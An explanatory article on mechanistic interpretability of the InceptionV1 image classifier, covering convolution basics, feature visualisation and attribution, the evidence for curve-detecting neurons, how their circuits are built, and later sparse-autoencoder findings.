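# Sparse autoencoders on vision models: curve detectors and other interpretable features of convolutional networks

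## Convolutional networks and the tools for reading their neurons

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its output by examining the parts inside it. Much of the early work studied image classifiers, especially InceptionV1, a network from 2014. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI described a small group of units in InceptionV1, called curve detectors, that each respond to curved lines at one orientation. Many other units responded to mixtures of unrelated things. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that expresses a layer's activity as a sum of simpler parts. Gorton found curve detectors that had not been visible in any single unit.

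### Convolution and activation vectors

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns this grid into a new one using filters. A filter is a block of weights that covers a small patch of the input; one that spans 7 by 7 pixels and all three colours has 147 weights. At each patch, the layer multiplies every input value by the corresponding weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The filter then moves to the next patch with the same weights. The distance it moves is the stride, and a stride of two halves the width and height of the output.

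One filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, which researchers call a channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, and the next layer processes them just as the first layer processed the three colours.

Each sum also passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. For a stride of one, the activation of channel c at position (x, y) is

h[x, y, c] = max(0, b_c + Σ W_c[i, j, k] · a[x+i, y+j, k])

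where a is the layer's input, W_c and b_c are the weights and bias of channel c, and the sum runs over the positions i, j in the patch and the input channels k. Without the ReLU, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large linear operation, and depth would add nothing.

In the research on InceptionV1, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is one filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for the channel. A slice at one channel shows where in the image that neuron responded. A column at one position contains the values of all the neurons there and is called an activation vector. One image therefore yields a grid of activation vectors, one for each of many overlapping patches. The InceptionV1 layer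 that contains the best-known curve detectors has 480 neurons and a 28 by 28 grid, so one image gives 784 vectors of 480 numbers each.

Every possible combination of activations in a layer is a point in activation space, and each neuron is one axis of that space. A direction in the space is a weighted combination of neurons. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, and the combined direction corresponded to black-and-white mosaics. The question of whether the axes deserve more attention than other directions recurs throughout the subject.

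A neuron's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its value at one position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a chain of layers with filter widths k and strides s:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, times the product of all earlier strides. Neurons in later layers therefore take in more of the image, and the field grows faster each time the grid shrinks. This formula gives the field's outer limit, but pixels near the centre can influence the neuron through more paths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective field has a roughly Gaussian profile and fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

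### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet, and it won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 classes. About a hundred of the classes are dog breeds, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, which helps to explain why so many of the network's neurons respond to fur, snouts and ears.

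The network begins with three ordinary convolutional layers (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2), followed by nine "mixed" layers (mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b). At several points a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 window, halves the grid's width and height. After mixed5b the network averages each of 1,024 channels over the remaining 7 by 7 grid and computes the class scores from those averages. The first five layers, which researchers call early vision, contain 1,056 neurons. The receptive fields below come from applying the formula to the widest path through each layer, including pooling steps.

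| Layer | Operation | Grid | Neurons | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 56×56 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56×56 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | four branches | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | four branches | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |

By mixed4b the widest path covers 235 pixels, more than the whole image.

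A mixed layer splits into four branches that take the same input. The first applies 1×1 convolutions, which combine channels at a single position. The second applies 3×3 convolutions, the third applies 5×5 convolutions, and the fourth applies max pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution. The layer then joins the four outputs into one activation vector. In mixed3b, the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 neurons, in that order. Szegedy and colleagues wanted each layer to capture patterns at several scales, though they say they chose these filter sizes more for convenience than necessity.

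Large filters require a lot of computation, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches each start with a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch first reduces 256 input channels to 32, which cuts its weights from about 614,000 to about 85,000. The branches also matter for studying neurons, because neurons in one branch cannot use what the other branches compute until the layer ends. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that neurons of one kind are often concentrated in a single branch, most visibly in the small 5×5 branches.

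Researchers name neurons in two ways. In the older style, 3b:379 means channel 379 of mixed3b. Gorton writes the same neuron as mixed3b/n/379, with "n" for neuron, so that mixed3b/f/95 can stand for a feature that a sparse autoencoder learned from that layer. The numbers are positions in the vector, and their order has no meaning except to indicate which branch a channel belongs to. The branch outputs are joined in the order 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling, so channels 320 to 415 of mixed3b, counting from zero, belong to the 5×5 branch, including 379.

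This network received so much attention partly because it is small. The online journal Distill, which published most of the early studies, puts it at around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also write in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that they used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. A network chosen for its legibility is a favourable case, so results from it need checking in other networks before anyone treats them as facts about neural networks in general.

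### Feature visualisation, dataset examples and attribution

Feature visualisation produces an image that makes a chosen neuron respond strongly. It starts from random noise. A computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps for most of their images. The target can be the neuron at one position, the neuron across the whole image, or any other direction in activation space.

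Done naively, this produces an image full of fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers usually address this by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns robust to those changes remain. They can also constrain the image with a second model that has learned what photographs look like. The results are more realistic, but it becomes hard to tell which parts of the image are due to the neuron and which to the second model.

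The method's strength is that it separates causes from correlates, since everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. Its main weakness is that it usually produces a single extreme example, which may show only one facet of what the neuron responds to. For example, the plain visualisation of channel 143 in mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that pushed the images to differ from one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed that it detects this texture, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

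Photographs used in this way are called dataset examples. A researcher collects these real images, or crops of them, by running a large dataset through the network and recording the neuron's activation on each. They show what the neuron responds to in practice, and they can expose a second kind of stimulus that the optimised image missed. On their own, however, they cannot identify the cause of a response. Neuron 3b:379, for example, detects curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) points out that many of the images that activate it most strongly are clocks, which have clear curves. Someone who saw only those images could easily conclude that the neuron detects clocks.

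Looking only at the strongest examples is also risky because a neuron might respond strongly to one thing and weakly to something quite different, and the strongest examples would show only the first. Weak responses are also far more common than strong ones, at least for the curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues measured, so this approach leaves out most of the neuron's responses. Gorton therefore divides the range from zero to a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and samples images at random from each, citing earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on "interpretability illusions" in a language model. This sample covers the whole range, but it gives rare strong responses as much weight as common weak ones.

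Attribution estimates how much each part of the network, or of the image, contributed to the result for a single image. A common method multiplies a neuron's activation by how quickly the output changes as that activation changes. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, it can indicate how much a floppy-ear detector added to the score for that breed. Attribution to pixels gives a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that saliency maps are limited because a single pixel means little apart from its neighbours and the usual map covers only one class.

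The multiplication is an approximation when several layers separate cause and effect, because each ReLU between them can switch on or off as activations change. In 2018 no attribution method was generally accepted, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suspected that all of them were somewhat wrong. Attribution is much more accurate between neighbouring layers, because a neuron's value before its ReLU is a weighted sum of the activations below it, so each input's share is its activation times its weight. Cammarata and colleagues rely on this to find which parts of an image excited a curve detector. A small error remains in the 5×5 branches, where the bottleneck has its own ReLU. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Zoom In* that they leave out this ReLU when they merge the weights on either side of it into one set.

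### The dispute over meaningful neurons

By the late 2010s these tools had produced striking pictures, but researchers disagreed about what they meant. On the traditional account of deep learning, each layer combines the features of the layer below into more abstract ones, from edges to shapes to objects, and individual neurons stand for things a person could name. Many researchers thought this was almost obvious, while others had evidence for doubting it. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. A year later, Brendel and Bethge showed that a model built on small local patches of an image could approximate such networks surprisingly well. If a classifier can rely mostly on texture and small patches, a neuron that appears to detect dogs may only detect fur.

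Olah and colleagues add that the two sides often lacked the words to state their disagreement. A detector for an object and a detector for a texture that usually accompanies it respond to nearly the same photographs, so lists of top-activating images could not have settled the question. Researchers can distinguish the two only by testing unusual inputs, such as the spoon, or by examining how the neuron computes its response.

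Researchers also disagreed about whether neurons were the right things to study. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions in activation space seemed just as meaningful as single neurons, which would make the neuron an arbitrary unit of study. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly agreed with the later finding. In their experience, random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. They did not measure how often, and they hand-picked the random directions they published.

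Few researchers disputed interpretations of the first layer. Its filters act directly on red, green and blue values, so a researcher can display the weights as small pictures without optimisation or a search through a dataset. Different networks repeatedly learn many Gabor filters, which are striped patches that respond to an edge at a particular orientation. Weights above the first layer act on other neurons, so they cannot be displayed this way, and almost every claim about those layers was open to challenge. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves as their test case because a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge, is easy to draw artificially, and has detectors close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

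## How curve-detecting neurons behave

Cammarata and colleagues classify ten neurons in layer mixed3b as curve detectors. Each one responds to curved lines and boundaries at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues put the radius of these curves at around 60 pixels. A complete circle of that size would be 120 pixels across, wider than the neurons' 91-pixel receptive field, so only an arc of it fits. Neurons for circles, spirals and S-curves use curves as components but do not count as curve detectors, and neither do neurons for straight lines or sharp corners.

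Cammarata and colleagues suspected that arguments over whether a neuron "detects curves" often mixed up several claims. It is fairly easy to show that a curve is present when such a neuron fires strongly. They also defended four claims that are more contentious, and different experiments are relevant to each.

| Claim | Meaning | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves make the neuron fire, rather than something that often accompanies curves | Feature visualisation, attribution |
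| Generality | The neuron responds to curves of many radii, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture | Computer-drawn curves |
| Purity | The neuron has no meaningful second function | Hand-labelled photographs, attribution |
| Family | Together, the neurons cover all orientations | Rotated photographs, radial tuning curves |

Curve detectors also respond weakly to edges and angles. The purity claim allows for these responses, which Cammarata and colleagues regard as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves.

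### Causes of firing

Feature visualisation gives the most direct evidence for causality. Optimising an image for any of the ten neurons produces curves, even when the researchers add a diversity term. If a neuron responded about equally to curves and to fur, some of those images should have contained fur. Besides the curve, the images contain opposite hues on either side of it and short lines perpendicular to it.

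An optimised image shows only an extreme case, so Cammarata and colleagues also used photographs. They concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379, because they had to do some of the work by hand.

This neuron is usually inactive. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. Among positive values, frequency falls exponentially as activation increases. Photographs sampled at random from different parts of the range change gradually in content. The strongest activations come from curves much like the one in the feature visualisation, and weaker ones from curves that are too flat, slightly off-orientation or flawed in some other way. Values near zero mostly come from straight lines or images with no arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The most negative values come from curves rotated even further from that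 orientation, so a curve facing the wrong way suppresses the neuron more than no curve does.

To find out which part of each photograph mattered, the researchers used attribution, here the activations in mixed3a times their weights to 3b:379:

A[i, j, k] = W[i, j, k] · a[x+i, y+j, k]

Here i and j range over a 5 by 5 patch and k over the 256 neurons of mixed3a, which gives 6,400 numbers for a single value of 3b:379. That is too many to read directly, so the researchers used feature visualisation to make an image that excites the same mixed3a neurons in the same places and proportions. They took absolute values, so the image includes whatever inhibited 3b:379 as well as whatever excited it. Many of these images revealed a faint curve in photographs that had seemed to contain none.

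### Labelling 800 photographs

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation units. An image counted as a "curve" if it had an arc at roughly the right orientation across most of its width, and as an "imperfect curve" if the arc had at least one significant defect. Images with no curve were labelled "unrelated", and those with a curve more than 45 degrees off were labelled "opposing". The labels separated well by activation. Almost all the images that strongly activated the neuron were curves, and the opposing curves were at the negative end of the activation range.

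3b:379 looks like a worse curve detector once the labels are weighted by how often each level of activation occurs. Most of the neuron's firings are weak, and most weak firings were not labeled as curves. Most of the images that were labeled as curves came from the range where the neuron was silent or barely active. Taken at face value, this would mean that the neuron misses most curves and usually fires for something else.

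Cammarata and colleagues suggested weighting each activation level x by its size as well as its probability, x·p(x). They argued against only counting firings because a weak activation has little effect on later layers. The sum of x·p(x) over all levels is the neuron's average activation, so each term is that level's contribution to the average.

A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that out of 1,000 positions, a neuron is silent at 890, fires with strength 10 at 100 and fires with strength 100 at the other 10. The weak and strong firings each contribute 1 to the average activation (10 × 0.1 and 100 × 0.01), for a total of 2. If a tenth of the weak firings and all of the strong ones come from curves, then curves account for 20 of the 110 firings (18%) but 1.1 of the 2 units of average activation (55%).

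For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together also make up 55% by this measure. An exponential distribution has a similar effect to the example, since the strongest 19% of firings supply half of the total. The measure may even understate the importance of strong activations, because a max-pooling step passes on only the largest value in each window.

Labelling errors may explain why so many curve labels fell where the neuron did not fire. In the example, if the labeller wrongly saw a curve in just 1% of the 890 positions where the neuron did not fire, that would produce about nine false curves, nearly as many as the ten strong firings. Cammarata and colleagues did not publish a precision-recall curve, the standard way to report what share of firings are correct and what share of curves a detector finds, because such labelling errors would have dominated it.

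The labels do not explain the remaining 45% of the average activation. The researchers attribute this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. There is some evidence of labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had an afterimage effect and could no longer tell whether a subtle curve was real. Attribution pictures then showed curves that the labelling had missed. The researchers wrote that 3b:379 seems to be "a superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

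The attribution pictures are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the curve in them may come from the neuron's weights and not from the photograph. The pictures are built partly from those weights, which are largest for inputs that form a curve, and the optimisation can turn faint activations into a clear drawing. A better check would be to ask several people to mark any curves in the photographs without telling them which neuron was involved. Without such a check, 55% is better treated as one labeller's rough lower estimate than as a measurement of how selectively the neuron responds to curves.

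### Drawn curves and angles

Clean curves are rare in photographs, and photographs are not labeled with the radius and orientation of their curves. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew their own curves, following similar experiments on biological neurons. They varied the orientation and curvature, then plotted each neuron's response as a heat map with one property on each axis.

Simple drawings activated the neurons strongly. The best ones raised the activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and they matched the feature visualisation in both orientation and curvature. The neurons also responded to curves with a wide range of radii. Changing the colour of the drawing or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the generality claim. The particular colours matter little, but Olah and colleagues report that the neurons respond more when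 the two sides of a curve differ in colour.

The region of strong response on the heat map is roughly a triangle, narrow for nearly straight lines and wide for tight curves, because a tighter curve contains more orientations and is more likely to include the one the neuron responds to. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so a 60-pixel arc turns through about 57 degrees at a radius of 60 pixels and about 115 degrees at a radius of 30 pixels.

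The triangles are not smooth. Thin streaks, which the researchers call wisps, run through them where a tiny change in radius or orientation moves the activation by several standard deviations, even though a person would barely notice the change. Edge detectors in the earlier layer conv2d1 are fragile in the same way. This fragility qualifies the claim that the neurons detect curves in general, because a neuron can respond to many kinds of curves and still be unreliable for a particular one. The researchers also point out that they varied only two properties, and that some of the many other ways images can differ probably affect the neuron even more.

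The neurons also tolerate large radii, and a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius. They respond partially to edges within a narrow band of orientations, so perhaps they respond to any shape with a line at the right orientation, curved or not. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles, each made of two straight lines.

The responses formed two lines on the heat map, each marking the drawings in which one arm of the angle ran along the tangent of the preferred curve. The strongest responses came where the lines met, at the angle that most resembled the curve. As the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the peak response rose each time, and the two lines filled in until they became the familiar triangle. An angle therefore excites the neuron to the extent that it approximates a curve, as expected of a curve detector that combines short line segments. The response of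 a detector for any line at the right orientation should not have risen so steadily with the rounding.

Drawn curves have since become a standard way to compare units. In the 2021 paper *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used them to show that curve neurons with weights set by hand respond much as the learned ones do across radii and orientations. Gorton later repeated the test on the same ten neurons and on features from a sparse autoencoder.

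### The family and its gaps

To test the claim that the ten neurons form a family, Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that excited one curve detector and rotated them. The neuron's response fell off on either side of its preferred orientation in a roughly Gaussian bump, and as it fell, the next neuron began to respond. A plot of several neurons' responses to one rotating stimulus is called a joint tuning curve. Tuning curves come from neuroscience, and Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on the lack of tuning curves in their work and on the importance of families of neurons.

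*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) reported that units in convolutional networks typically had several response peaks as pictured objects rotated, whereas neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex often had one. Its examples include units from the second-last layer of AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, and objects such as shoes and staples, so they are not directly comparable with early curve detectors. Still, they make it less likely that the clean, single bumps in curve detectors' responses are just a product of the method.

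Rotating a photograph turns the texture and shading along with the curve. Drawings avoid this problem, and the responses to them can be plotted compactly as a radial tuning curve, which places orientation around a circle and the neuron's response along the radius. Each neuron appears as a petal pointing towards its preferred orientation, so a whole family fits into one figure. The format also works for other architectures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used it for features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the second layer of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. Each feature responded at a specific angle, and together they covered the full range of angles.

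In mixed3b, the petals of the radial tuning curve leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. These gaps must come from uneven spacing between the neurons' preferred orientations. Ten neurons spread evenly over 360 degrees would be 36 degrees apart, and their responses would overlap, since 3b:379 stops responding only at roughly 45 degrees from its preferred orientation.

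Cammarata and colleagues offered a partial explanation. The layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations and help to fill the gaps. But these neurons are not among the original ten, so the claim about the family was too strong as first stated. When a double curve neuron fires, one also cannot tell from its activation alone which of the two curves is present. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the original neurons as covering orientation coarsely, with gaps. Gorton's sparse autoencoder later found curve detectors in several of the gaps and largely split one of the double curve neurons into separate curves.

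### Curve neurons in neighbouring layers

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, and their radial tuning curves differ by layer. The curve neurons in conv2d2 are small. Some respond to several nested curves at the same orientation, which may help later neurons respond to a range of radii. Others respond to an edge with lines protruding from it.

Each conv2d2 neuron responds to one continuous range of orientations, as in mixed3b, but also responds weakly to the opposite range, 180 degrees away. The researchers call these weak responses echoes. Curve detectors in mixed3a still have echoes, but those in mixed3b do not.

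A likely reason is that a curve and its opposite are similar in the middle. An arch and a bowl both have a horizontal stretch there, and a small receptive field may not cover much more than that. This is consistent with the observation by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, that shape detectors in conv2d2 still fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shape.

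Fel and colleagues describe such repeats in terms of waves. If θ is the angle from the preferred orientation, a simple model of the response is

r(θ) = max(0, a cos θ + b cos 2θ)

The first wave has one peak per full turn and the second has two. Their sum is a + b at the preferred orientation and b − a at the opposite one, so the neuron has an echo whenever b is larger than a. Fel and colleagues found a two-peaked component in a group of directions they learned from InceptionV1's activations, and they conclude that curve neurons whose responses repeat at 180 degrees use it. But they measured the component in the learned directions, so its role in individual neurons' echoes is still an inference.

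By layer mixed4a, the category of curve detector becomes less clear. The neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant, which explains the other angles. Cammarata and colleagues therefore describe it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. They think many of the curve neurons in this layer are better understood as responding to particular objects, but they concede that the choice of description is partly a judgement call.

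Curve detectors in many models respond more strongly to a curve when short perpendicular lines are added to its inside or outside. This effect, called combing, explains why such lines appear in the detectors' feature visualisations. It also occurs in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and in detectors for straight lines. There is weak evidence of it in biology too, since one of the images that most strongly activated a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex was a circle with lines protruding from it.

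There is no agreed explanation for combing. Many curves in modern photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, and the network may have learned the combination. The neurons might also help detect fur. Or perpendicular lines may give more contrast with the curve than a plain background does.

The remaining proposal is that combing is a side effect of how the network computes lines. A line detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture, and it seems to do so partly through weak inhibition from nearby parallel lines. Excitation from perpendicular lines may be an easy way to deliver this inhibition while limiting its strength. In conv2d1, perpendicular lines inhibit edge detectors, so a line parallel to the curve would silence a detector for perpendicular edges that excites the curve neuron. This can remove no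 more excitation than that detector was contributing, and the network would not need dedicated neurons in the previous layer to achieve it. When Cammarata and colleagues used the curve neurons to trace outlines in photographs, combing produced unwanted strokes at right angles to the lines they were tracing.

### Whether a rare second meaning would show up

Purity is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because it requires showing that something is absent. Olah and colleagues call a feature pure if it responds to only one property of the input, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The experiments on 3b:379 make it very unlikely that the neuron responds about equally to curves and to something else, but it could still have a weaker or rarer second meaning.

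Suppose 3b:379 also responded weakly to a particular kind of fur, and this fur caused one in a thousand of its firings. ImageNet's training set has about 1.2 million photographs, each with 784 positions in mixed3b. At a firing rate of 11%, the neuron would fire roughly 100 million times, including 100,000 times because of fur. Yet feature visualisation would probably miss the response to fur. The optimisation rewards high activation even with the diversity term, so it tends to produce another version of the curve rather than a weak stimulus.

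The hand-labelled sample would not be much more reliable. If all 800 images had been drawn at random from the neuron's firings, the chance of including no fur would be 0.999^800, or about 45%. Sampling equally from each band of activation over-represents strong responses, which are rare, and under-represents weak ones, which are common. This makes the sample more likely to include a second stimulus that causes strong responses, but less likely to include one that causes weak responses. Even if some fur did appear, the labeller would only mark it "unrelated", a category that already contained many photographs with curves too subtle for the labeller to notice.

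Drawn stimuli can only reveal responses to features that researchers chose to draw. Drawings of curves and angles, for example, would not reveal a response to fur. Rotated photographs have the same limitation because they were chosen for already exciting the neuron. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) makes the related point that Cammarata and colleagues identified orientation by hand as the property to vary.

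Attribution is better suited to testing whether fur caused a firing. If it did, the largest contributions should come from texture neurons in mixed3a, not from early curve detectors. But someone would first have to look at one of the relevant photographs. For 4a:406, the radial tuning curve showed something odd, which the photographs then explained. A weak response to fur would not show up in a plot made from drawn curves.

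Olah and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list seven arguments that these neurons detect curves and say that together they do not fully rule out a rare secondary case. They conclude that any other stimulus must be rare or must cause weaker activations, which is about as much as the experiments can support. Three of the arguments rely on the neurons' weights. These have an advantage here because the weights include every input that could excite the neuron, even if nobody has found a photograph that does so. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

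## How the network builds curve detectors, and the other early features beside them

Mixed3b is the fifth layer of InceptionV1, so a curve detector there is only a few steps from the pixels. The network builds curve detectors in stages, from edges, short lines and small curves. According to Rohin Shah's summary of *Curve Circuits* for the Alignment Newsletter, each stage works in much the same way, with a neuron having positive weights to simpler shapes that lie along the line or curve it detects.

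### From edges to curves

The Gabor filters in the first layer, conv2d0, almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so one responds when the left side of an edge is dark and the other when the right side is. A neuron in conv2d1 that adds the two responds in both cases. Ignoring biases, if the first filter's weighted sum is g, the second's is −g, and the total after the ReLUs is

max(0, g) + max(0, −g) = |g|

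Researchers call such neurons complex Gabors. These neurons also combine filters that are tuned slightly differently, which makes the neurons less sensitive to the edge's exact position.

The next layer, conv2d2, takes in 3 by 3 patches, so its neurons can respond to how edges are arranged. A line detector combines edges of the same orientation arranged in a row, and a tiny curve detector combines short edge segments that form a bend. About a quarter of the neurons in this layer could count as line detectors. Mixed3a has more line detectors and larger "early curve" detectors, and the curve detectors in mixed3b use both.

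Olah and colleagues illustrate the final step with one early curve detector in mixed3a and one curve detector in mixed3b. A 5×5 block of weights connects them, with one weight for each relative position. When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The mixed3b neuron therefore responds when short curves of the right orientation line up to form a longer one.

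If the early curve detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative instead. If the two orientations differ only slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the curves line up better.

The negative weights explain why, in photographs, curves facing the wrong way pushed 3b:379 further below zero than images with no curves did. They may also explain why echoes, the weak responses to opposite curves, disappear between mixed3a and mixed3b. An upward-facing curve weakly excites the early detectors for downward-facing curves, but it strongly excites those for upward-facing curves, which inhibit the downward-facing detector in mixed3b. Setting the negative weights to zero and plotting the tuning curves again would test this explanation.

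### Rotated copies of one circuit

The ten curve detectors use roughly the same circuit, turned to different angles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance. In group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, a function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of the ten neurons' responses at one position, and g is a rotation about that position. Rotating the image has the same effect as leaving it alone and moving each response along to the next neuron in the family.

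Weights with a matching symmetry produce this behaviour. Let W[φ→θ](p) be the weight at position p from an early curve detector with orientation φ to a curve detector with orientation θ. Turning everything by an angle α should then leave the weight unchanged:

W[φ+α → θ+α](R p) = W[φ → θ](p)

where R rotates the position by α. Olah and colleagues show this pattern in four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, whose blocks of weights turn along with their orientations. They chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the rest of the family is probably messier. Quarter turns are also the only rotations that map a square grid exactly onto itself. At most other angles the rotated weights would fall between grid positions, and the symmetry can only be approximate.

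The range of orientations a family covers depends on the shape. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors only need to cover 180 degrees, and some detectors for hatched textures repeat every 90 degrees. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on mixed3b's responses to images in 16 rotations and their mirror images. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn.

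Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers, and some families of colour detectors vary in hue. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts, become more common.

The network can also build features that don't depend on orientation. A large circle detector in mixed4a combines curve detectors of different orientations. What the researchers call an "evolute" detector combines curves that face away from the centre.

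Equivariance makes the curve circuit much easier to describe, because someone who understands one detector mostly understands the other nine. Rohin Shah estimates that it makes the description about fifty times simpler. But how much it helps depends on how closely the detectors match. Olah and colleagues warn that one neuron in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which anyone who studied only the general pattern would miss.

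The researchers also trained a new model, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which they forced half the neurons to have 16 rotated copies each. Its accuracy was very poor because they made no effort to tune it, but it still learned recognisable curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction. Since the design guaranteed the rotated copies, the more informative result is that the same basic shapes appeared, which the researchers count as a successful prediction. They support the resemblance with feature visualisations, which are weaker evidence than they have for the original ten neurons.

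### A curve circuit written by hand

If this account of the weights is right, it should be possible to write a curve detector without training one. Olah built such a network, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. Olah (2020) reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, from the first filters up to the curve detectors. Rohin Shah adds that these weights were set without looking at the original network, and that the circuit has around 50,000 parameters.

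The handwritten neurons respond to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones, which is good evidence that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. It would be hard to write working weights from a vague or badly mistaken account of the circuit.

The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm comes from its trained weights, where researchers can see the same arrangement of positive and negative connections. Matching responses would not be enough, because networks with quite different weights could respond alike to simple drawings.

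Unlike the original, the copy is not robust to changes in colour and texture, so the learned circuit must include something the handwritten one lacks. The comparison uses only drawn curves, so it provides little evidence about purity.

### The other early families

Olah and colleagues sorted the 1,056 neurons of early vision into families by hand. In the 2020 talk, Olah said the group could account for about 80% of these layers. They understood about 3,000 of the whole network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well".

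The 80% figure includes many early neurons for which the evidence is weaker than it is for curve detectors. The researchers devoted an entire article to some neurons and only a few minutes to others, and they regarded some families as just convenient groupings. Mixed3b was especially difficult because some of its neurons seem to be partway to detecting animal parts but still respond to many other things.

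Gorton later tested the families with less reliance on human judgement, by measuring how similar the learned features were and plotting them in two dimensions. The clusters largely matched the families researchers had proposed. The measure compares two features under whichever rotation or reflection makes them most alike, so it groups rotated copies by design. But it does not force curves, lines and textures into separate clusters, so their separation is better evidence that the families are real.

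Colour contrast detectors, among the simplest families, respond to one hue on one side and roughly the opposite hue on the other, such as green beside purple. Rotating a detector by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping its hues. In one circuit that Olah and colleagues describe, a line detector gets positive weights from colour contrasts across the line, whatever the hues, and negative weights from contrasts at right angles to it. Curve detectors take input from line detectors, which probably helps explain why they respond more when the two sides of a curve differ in colour.

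High-low frequency detectors were more surprising. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) reports fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth patterns on the other. A typical stimulus is a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neurons can also respond where there is no object boundary, for example to the text of a watermark.

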